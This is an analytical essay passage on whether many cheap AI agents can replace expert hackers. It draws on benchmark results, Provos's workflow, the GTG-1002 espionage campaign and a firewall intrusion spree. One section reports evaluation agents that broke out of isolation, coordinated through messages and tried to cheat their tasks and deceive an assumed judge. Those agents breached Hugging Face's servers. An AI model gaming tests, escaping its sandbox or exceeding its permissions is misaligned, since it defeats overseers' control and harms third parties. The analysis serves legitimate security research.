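The security company Hacktron tested repetition more directly in *Why Mythos doesn't matter for us*. It measured how often different models found two serious flaws that the company had discovered in a program that controls logins. The smallest OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano, found the first flaw in one of ten runs, at $2.80 a run. Claude Opus 4.6 found it in all seven of its runs, at $79 each. If nano's true success rate is 10%, twenty runs have an 88% chance of finding the flaw and cost $56 in total, less than the price of one Opus run.

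But twenty runs of nano would produce about 1,560 findings, while one run of Opus produces about 260. The $23 saving would disappear if checking each of the extra 1,300 findings cost more than two cents. Removing duplicates would reduce the number to check, but Hacktron ran this comparison before its checking stage and didn't measure how many findings were false. Repeated runs may also not help some models at all. Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't find the first flaw in any of its ten runs. A small Google model found both flaws more reliably than Opus did overall, for under $4 a run.

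The best evidence on detection comes from Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, who compared 24 combinations of models and software on one real program that manages access to AI models. Its flaws were not public at the time, so the models couldn't have remembered them from published reports. Each model checked its own findings, and the researchers then put what remained through further review. The table shows averages over two runs for some of the models:

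| Model | Confirmed security flaws per run | Share of reports not confirmed | Cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121 | 15.0% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 10.6% | $0.11 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 96 | 8.8% | $0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 5.9% | $0.87 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.5 | 16.8% | $0.05 |
| Opus 5 | 76.5 | 15.8% | $1.34 |
| Minimax-M3 | 69.5 | 34.5% | $0.28 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21 | 20.8% | $0.01 |

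On this program, GLM-5.3-Flash found about as many flaws as GPT-5.6 Sol at a seventeenth of the cost per flaw, so a single inexpensive model can replace a more expensive one here without a crowd. Gemma-4-31B was cheaper still but found far fewer flaws. A better prompt and a map of how the program's parts connect raised its findings from 13 to 25.5 per run, but the same help made no difference to the 80 that GPT-5.5 found.

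Using different models also helped. Together the models found 265 security flaws, but the best one found only 60% of these in its two runs, and 38 were each found by only one model. An attacker who can use any flaw therefore gains from a mixed group, as in the bug-bounty programmes, even though models often share blind spots.

The shares of unconfirmed reports were lower than in the example of 10,000 functions, where all but one of about 2,000 reports were false, because the tested program had hundreds of flaws in roughly 150 files. In well-defended software with very few flaws left, the same model would produce a much higher share of false reports. When checking their reports, the models also discarded about a tenth of the real flaws they had found. If three successive checks each discarded a tenth of the remaining real flaws, more than a quarter would be lost.

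A leading model isn't necessarily the best at finding every kind of flaw. In *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, Semgrep reports that for one type of website flaw, Mythos came 15th out of 17 configurations in the share of known flaws it found. A freely available model did better for $4.29 a run. But Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method, and Mythos had been set up to look for many types of flaw at once.

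### Testing suspected flaws by running the code

Running code to check a suspected flaw is cheaper than having an expert read the code. If a harmless test makes the program fail in the predicted way, the flaw is real. Niels Provos built a workflow around this idea and described it in *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* (2026), which APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, republished. One agent directs the investigation and chooses which specialised agent works next. The others suggest possible flaws, build tests and record their results in a shared journal.

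Provos first tried to reproduce the OpenBSD discovery. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-priced model, identified the flaw but didn't produce a test to prove it. Provos then used the stronger Opus 4.6, with some manual steering, to crash the system. He had added the faulty code to OpenBSD himself in 1998, so unlike an ordinary operator, he knew which code to examine and what a correct answer looked like. The objection to Fort's first experiment applies here too.

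His later investigations are better evidence because they found previously unreported flaws in four widely used projects. In one project, the freely available model GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw and built a test that confirmed it. An investigation cost about $30 with Sonnet and $150 with Opus. GLM 5.1 cost about as much as Sonnet because it used nearly three times as many tokens. A smaller model couldn't run the workflow at all, so more attempts were no substitute for a minimum level of ability.

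Provos also returned to a stronger model for harder work, guiding Opus 4.7 himself through an analysis of how serious the 18-year-old flaw was. So the evidence supports using cheaper models to check flaws when a program can run the test for them, but it is much weaker when checking requires judging what an attacker could do with the flaw.

### Building the exploit

Fort also asked his models how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. He told them which protections were missing, and they generally gave sensible answers. He then described the main practical obstacle Mythos had overcome in its attack and asked how they would solve it. None of them found Mythos's solution, which Fort called the genuinely creative step. Several suggested alternatives he thought plausible, but nobody tested them.

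Fort accepted that Mythos stands out at this kind of engineering, although he expected the gap to narrow if the smaller models had tools. Anthropic's Firefox results, described earlier, suggest how large the gap was. Mythos produced 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 produced two, so if both models had the same number of attempts, Opus needed about 90 times as many per exploit. Fort assumed that Mythos cost five times as much per token. On that assumption, if each attempt used the same number of tokens, Opus would still have cost about 18 times as much per exploit.

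Even that calculation assumes that Opus could eventually exploit the same flaws as Mythos, but Opus's two successes might have come from the easiest flaws. Opus 4.6 had also been a leading model only months earlier, unlike the small models in Fort's experiment. Heelan's QuickJS experiment showed that earlier models could write exploits for a simpler target. Substitution may therefore work for easy exploits, but there is no good evidence that it works for hard ones.

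### Carrying out a whole operation

An agent in a real attack also has to decide where to look. The security companies Wiz and Irregular tested how much this matters in 2025 with ten website challenges based on real incidents. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a specific website for each challenge, and all three models solved the same nine. Each success cost less than $10, including failed attempts.

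The companies then gave agents the whole domain that hosted the challenges, without saying which parts to examine. The agents solved fewer challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between sites and often abandoned promising leads, whereas the human tester concentrated on signs of weakness. The extra cost alone wouldn't deter an attacker, since most successes still cost less than $10. The unsolved challenges are the stronger evidence against substitution, because the same models could find those flaws when told where to look.

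Wiz also used an agent to investigate how an intruder had got into a customer's system. The agent received three leads and took about 500 actions in an hour without finding the cause. A human investigator then searched more widely and found it in about five minutes. The comparison was slightly unfair to the agent, because the investigator had learned from watching it fail and wasn't confined to the three leads. But a thousand copies of the agent, given the same leads, might all have searched in the same wrong place.

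These were leading models at the time, and newer ones are better at long operations. Cheaper ones have improved less, at least on AISI's corporate range, where GLM-5.2 got less than half as far as the best American models. For whole operations, the evidence doesn't support replacing a leading model with a group of cheap ones. This evidence is less informative about a mixed team like the one Provos used, in which a cheap model did the searching and a person with a stronger model handled the difficult part. An attacker who worked that way would need far fewer expert hours than the 2023 report assumes, even without replacing the expert completely.

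## Reports of real attacks by many agents or low-skilled users

In September 2025, attackers divided their work between people and AI agents, much as Provos did in his search for flaws, but they targeted real companies and governments. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002.

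### Spies who used agents

The group ran many copies of Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means five, the attackers got into about one target in six. We don't know how many of the targets a team of people would have breached without the agents.

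Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. The people chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether the agents could use the passwords they had collected, and what data to take at the end. The agents did most of the work between these decisions, including much of the sorting of stolen data.

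If these percentages refer to hours, agents worked four to nine hours for every hour of human work. In an attack needing 10,000 hours of work, people would then do only 1,000 to 2,000. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured effort, and its two detailed examples suggest an even smaller human share. In one, agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In the other, agents spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. The operators worked for only about 3–6% as long as the agents. The rest of the human effort presumably went into choosing targets, building the system that directed the agents and checking their results.

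That checking was necessary because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Each false report takes the attacker time to check, which raises the exchange rate and loosens the 2023 report's bound.

The agents seem more likely to have multiplied the output of experts who were already there than to have replaced experts. Anthropic describes the group as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, and there is evidence that it passed its access on to other teams for longer operations. However, Anthropic says nothing about the skills of the individual operators, and approving a recommendation in ten minutes may not require an expert. The company suggests that less experienced groups may now be able to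 carry out similar attacks, but this is a prediction, since nobody has reported what would happen if beginners ran the same system.

The 2023 report says that attackers of the most valuable targets might have to advance the state of the art. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools, and its own code mostly connected them to Claude. Yet Anthropic says that the group got into major technology companies and government agencies. So at least some valuable targets can be breached without new methods, and probably with fewer expert hours than the 2023 report's historical cases needed. Anthropic doesn't say how long any intrusion took from start to finish, so we can't compare one with the estimated attack time.

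### A low-skilled attacker and 600 firewalls

A few months later, Amazon found an attacker with much less skill. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February, or about 15 a day. A firewall controls traffic between a private network and the internet.

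Amazon's investigators judged that the attacker had low-to-medium technical ability, no known link to a state and probably a financial motive. The firewalls were exposed to the internet, and logging in took only a weak password. The investigators saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write programs, plan attacks and issue commands. The investigators thought a set of tools this large and varied would normally indicate a well-resourced development team.

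At several organisations, the attacker got past the firewall, obtained complete databases of login details and tried to reach the backups, which criminals often do before encrypting a victim's files and demanding a ransom. Amazon doesn't report that this attacker demanded a ransom.

At better-defended targets, the attacker largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated methods. The attacker's notes record repeated failures because organisations had updated their software or closed off the services the attacker wanted to reach. After breaking into one organisation, the attacker concluded in the notes that its most important systems were well protected. When blocked, the attacker usually moved on to an easier target.

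This looks like a real case of the capability leap that worried the 2023 report's author. AI tools let one person or a few people produce as much as a larger team, but the extra output didn't get them into well-defended systems. Against those targets, this attacker's exchange rate was effectively infinite, so the bound would have held but given a defender very little information.

That limit may not be permanent. Amazon found that the AI services produced technically accurate instructions, but the attacker couldn't adapt when conditions differed from the plan. The limit therefore came partly from the attacker, and an agent that could read the error and try something else might have got further. The agents that RAND tested only a few months later solved their challenges with almost no human help, although those challenges had no defenders.

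The figure of 600 counts devices rather than victims, and Amazon found signs that several devices sometimes belonged to the same organisation. Amazon also doesn't say how many devices the attacker tried, so we can't tell what share were open to a fairly unskilled attacker. It would be one in ten if the attacker tried 6,000 devices, but only one in a thousand if the attacker tried 600,000.

### Seven hundred agents against one company

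The closest thing to an attack by many agents happened by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

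Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. According to OpenAI, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

Agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

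However, these agents were well beyond the skill of an ordinary technically able person. They discovered previously unknown flaws and wrote working exploits for them. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly capable and had trained for persistence and collaboration. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading public model at the time. So the incident can show at most what using more agents adds when each is already skilled, not that many average hackers can replace an expert.

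Only a few agents took the most important steps. One found working login details for Hugging Face and, the next morning, a way to make the company's servers release private files. A different agent was the first to run its own commands there and became one of the main coordinators. Hundreds of others joined after the first breakthrough, and some specialised in particular parts of the attack. As in the earlier example of a quick route into a network, the average agent didn't need to find the way in, because one agent found it and told the others.

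The formula for repeated attempts leaves out this sharing because it treats every attempt as separate. METR also describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Some crashed or ended their own runs but left useful results behind. An agent working alone has no reason to do this, since it can't benefit from an experiment that ends its run. METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

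Those milestones mostly concerned the agents' attempts to cheat on the test, not the break-in at Hugging Face. METR says it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were, or how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. During the period METR studied, the agents never found the general way to cheat that they were looking for. The investigators also warn that their account may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were, because they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material.

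The agents also shared a blind spot. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce passing answers to their tasks. They didn't submit them because they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automated judge would look for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up this judge. One agent could have discovered that by submitting an answer. Instead, the group spent days looking for ways to deceive the judge, and a thousand more copies with the same mistaken belief would probably have done the same.

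We can use the incident for a rough test of the 2023 report's formula. Suppose that 700 agents worked at five times human speed, spent all their time on the attack and had 10,000 expert hours of work to do. The formula gives an attack time of just under three hours. The attack actually took about a day to get from the first breakthrough to widespread access, so the bound would have held.

But 700 may not be the right number. METR identified 11 agents as the most important coordinators of the attack. If 11 agents could have done the essential work alone, the formula would give about 182 hours, or more than a week. The real attack would then have been much faster than the supposed worst case, most likely because breaking into Hugging Face takes far fewer than 10,000 expert hours. Nobody has published an estimate of how long it would take human experts, so the incident doesn't give us a value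 for the exchange rate either.

OpenAI expects attackers to deliberately build groups of agents like this one, and considers this a credible near-term threat. An attacker could give the agents a clear target and keep them running, whereas the July agents were mainly trying to pass a test, and many stopped on 12 July for reasons METR couldn't establish. But the attacker would need access to models this capable and the money to run hundreds of copies for days.

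### How the three cases became public

We know about these attacks only because somebody noticed them and chose to publish an account. Each account also lacks a number that we would need to work out an exchange rate:

| Case | How it came to light | Main accounts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic detected misuse of its own model | Anthropic | The number and skill of the operators, and how long each intrusion took |
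| FortiGate firewalls | The attacker left plans and victims' data on a public server | AWS | How many devices the attacker tried |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed a breach, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents | OpenAI and METR | How long human experts would have needed |

This process picks up some kinds of attack more often than others. Amazon learned so much about the firewall attacker because the attacker was careless, and a more careful person with the same AI tools might have remained unknown. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, so an attacker using a freely available model on a private computer wouldn't appear in its reports. Attackers who fail completely rarely appear in any report. If 1,000 beginners tried to use AI agents last year and 999 failed, we might read only about the one who succeeded, and conclude that beginners are far more dangerous than they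 are.

The bias can also run the other way, because the best attackers are the least likely to get caught. So we can't use published cases to estimate how many average agents it typically takes to replace one expert, though one reliable case can still prove that a particular kind of attack is possible.

Even the cases that companies detect receive very different amounts of attention. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software and the groups behind it, links Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse to 37 labelled actors or operations. Anthropic gave GTG-1002 its own 13-page report because it thought the case was the first of its kind, so the case is unlikely to be typical.

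The companies also have their own interests. After describing the espionage campaign, Anthropic argues that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also make it crucial for defence. Amazon's account recommends several of its own security products. OpenAI, explaining a failure of its own controls, calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. The figures may still be right, but outsiders can't check most of them.

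METR's involvement makes the Hugging Face figures more reliable than the others. Its investigators took no payment, although they used free computing credits from OpenAI. They read transcripts that OpenAI said it hadn't edited. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the published version. METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where it notes otherwise.

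The two accounts still differ. METR says the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test scored them, while OpenAI emphasises that they were looking for solutions to their tasks. For what appears to be the same discovery, METR mentions two working sets of login details and OpenAI mentions 14. These differences don't affect the main findings, but they show how hard it is to reconstruct what 1,200 agents did, even with access to the records.

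### Why attackers spread out

The firewall attacker's habit of abandoning difficult targets makes economic sense. Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, explained why in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). He distinguished between scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people the attacker tries to reach, and targeted attacks, which require separate effort for each victim. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* gives spam as an example of a scalable attack, since sending ten million fraudulent emails costs hardly any more than sending five million once the equipment is in place.

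A targeted attacker spends more time on each person and reaches far fewer people, and so has to earn more from each one. Herley argued that this is profitable only if a few people have much more to steal than everyone else and the attacker can tell who they are.

Herley and Dinei Florêncio took the argument further in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) to explain why most internet users escape harm even though many neglect basic precautions. Someone who attacks millions of people has to make a profit on average, and can't study each of them closely enough to find the weakest point in their defences, though security specialists often assume that an attacker will find it. Their example is a person who uses their dog's name as a password. Knowing the name might occasionally open a bank account, but finding the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

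AI agents could change that calculation because they reduce the cost of working on each target separately. Suppose it costs $5 in human labour to find out the name of one person's dog, and that one name in 10,000 opens an account containing $500. Investigating a million people would cost $5 million and bring in $50,000. If an agent can find each name for one cent, the cost falls to $10,000 and the attacker makes a profit of $40,000. The agent can be considerably worse at the job than a person, as long as it is cheap enough.

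The blog post *Failure got cheap*, by lucavauda, summarises a simple model by Carlini and colleagues that applies the same reasoning to exploits. In the model, an exploit's value is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit. If development costs $50,000 and each victim is worth $100, the attacker needs 500 victims to break even. If agents can do the work for $500, five victims are enough. Programs with only a few hundred users, previously not worth an expert's time, then become worth attacking.

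GTG-1002 suggests that this is already happening to some extent with targeted attacks. In Anthropic's two examples, the operator spent between 7 and 30 minutes in total while the agents worked for hours. If choosing targets and checking false results didn't take too long, one person could supervise many intrusions at once. Herley's distinction blurs when an attacker can give each victim individual attention with little human time.

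### Many weak targets or one strong one

The 2023 report estimates the time needed to break into one valuable, well-defended target. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) accepts that protecting against every possible attack is appropriate where security is critical, but argues that it is entirely inappropriate for financially motivated crime against two billion internet users, where the attackers have limited gains and real costs. The 2023 estimate applies to the critical case and is of little help in assessing financially motivated crime at that scale.

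The report's system of a hundred agents does five hours of human work per hour. Against one strong target, it needs 83 days, or 833 days with an exchange rate of 10. A defender of a government network might reasonably decide that these agents are not an urgent problem.

Suppose the agents instead look for poorly protected small organisations. Each attempt takes five hours of ordinary work, and one in 20 succeeds. In the same 83 days, the agents can attempt 2,000 break-ins and succeed at about 100. These targets don't require expertise, so the agents' lack of it doesn't slow them down. The bound for the government network is still correct, but it doesn't cover the damage the agents are doing elsewhere.

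To estimate that damage, an analyst would need to know how many weak targets exist, how quickly the agents can find them and how much each break-in costs the victim. A more accurate estimate of how many average agents match one expert against strong targets would hardly help.

A hundred break-ins at small companies may still do less damage than one that shuts down a power grid, which is why the 2023 report concentrated on targets of that kind. The two dangers also call for different precautions. Amazon's main advice was to keep software up to date, protect passwords and require a second form of identification, which would make an organisation less attractive to an attacker who can easily move on to another target. These measures also help against a state, but a state that wants one particular network has more reason to keep trying.

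Weak targets can also lead to strong ones. Some of the firewalls in Amazon's case appeared to belong to companies that manage other organisations' networks, so an attacker who got into one could have reached many customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face began with login details that users had accidentally left in public. Attackers who search widely may find a route like this by chance, and it may take far fewer hours than a direct attack. The time to breach a strong target then depends partly on the security of weaker organisations connected to it, and a bound that leaves them out may be false.

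### People with ability but no skill

Cheap agents may also change who carries out attacks. In his Schneier on Security essay, Bruce Schneier argues that people who have an ability without the corresponding skill are often outsiders who aren't bound by a profession's rules. Any doctor knows how to poison someone, and any bridge engineer knows where to put explosives, but few of them commit murder. Schneier thinks this is because their long training also gives them a moral code. Someone can get the same ability from an AI system without going through that training.

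One of Schneier's readers offered a different explanation. Qualifying takes many years, during which a dangerous person has to hide their intentions from teachers who might fail them, so most people who want to do harm look for something easier. If this is right, training filters out dangerous people more than it teaches morals. But AI would weaken that filter too, so Schneier's conclusion doesn't depend on which explanation is correct.

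Another reader rejected the argument altogether. He wrote that people who want to kill can already find a way, and that our real protection is that treating others well is usually more rewarding. That may be true of violence, but it is less convincing for hacking, where an attacker can be in another country, may never meet the victims and has a fair chance of making money. The firewall attacker fits Schneier's description quite well, but GTG-1002 doesn't, since a state already had skilled hackers before it had AI agents.

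The 2023 report's formula has no term for the number of people who might start an attack. Suppose ten groups can carry out a certain attack, and each has a 1% chance of attempting it in a given year. We would expect one attempt every ten years. If AI gives the same ability to 10,000 people who are each as likely to attempt it, we would expect 100 attempts a year, even if each attack takes as long as before. If the newcomers are less restrained, as Schneier fears, we would expect even more.
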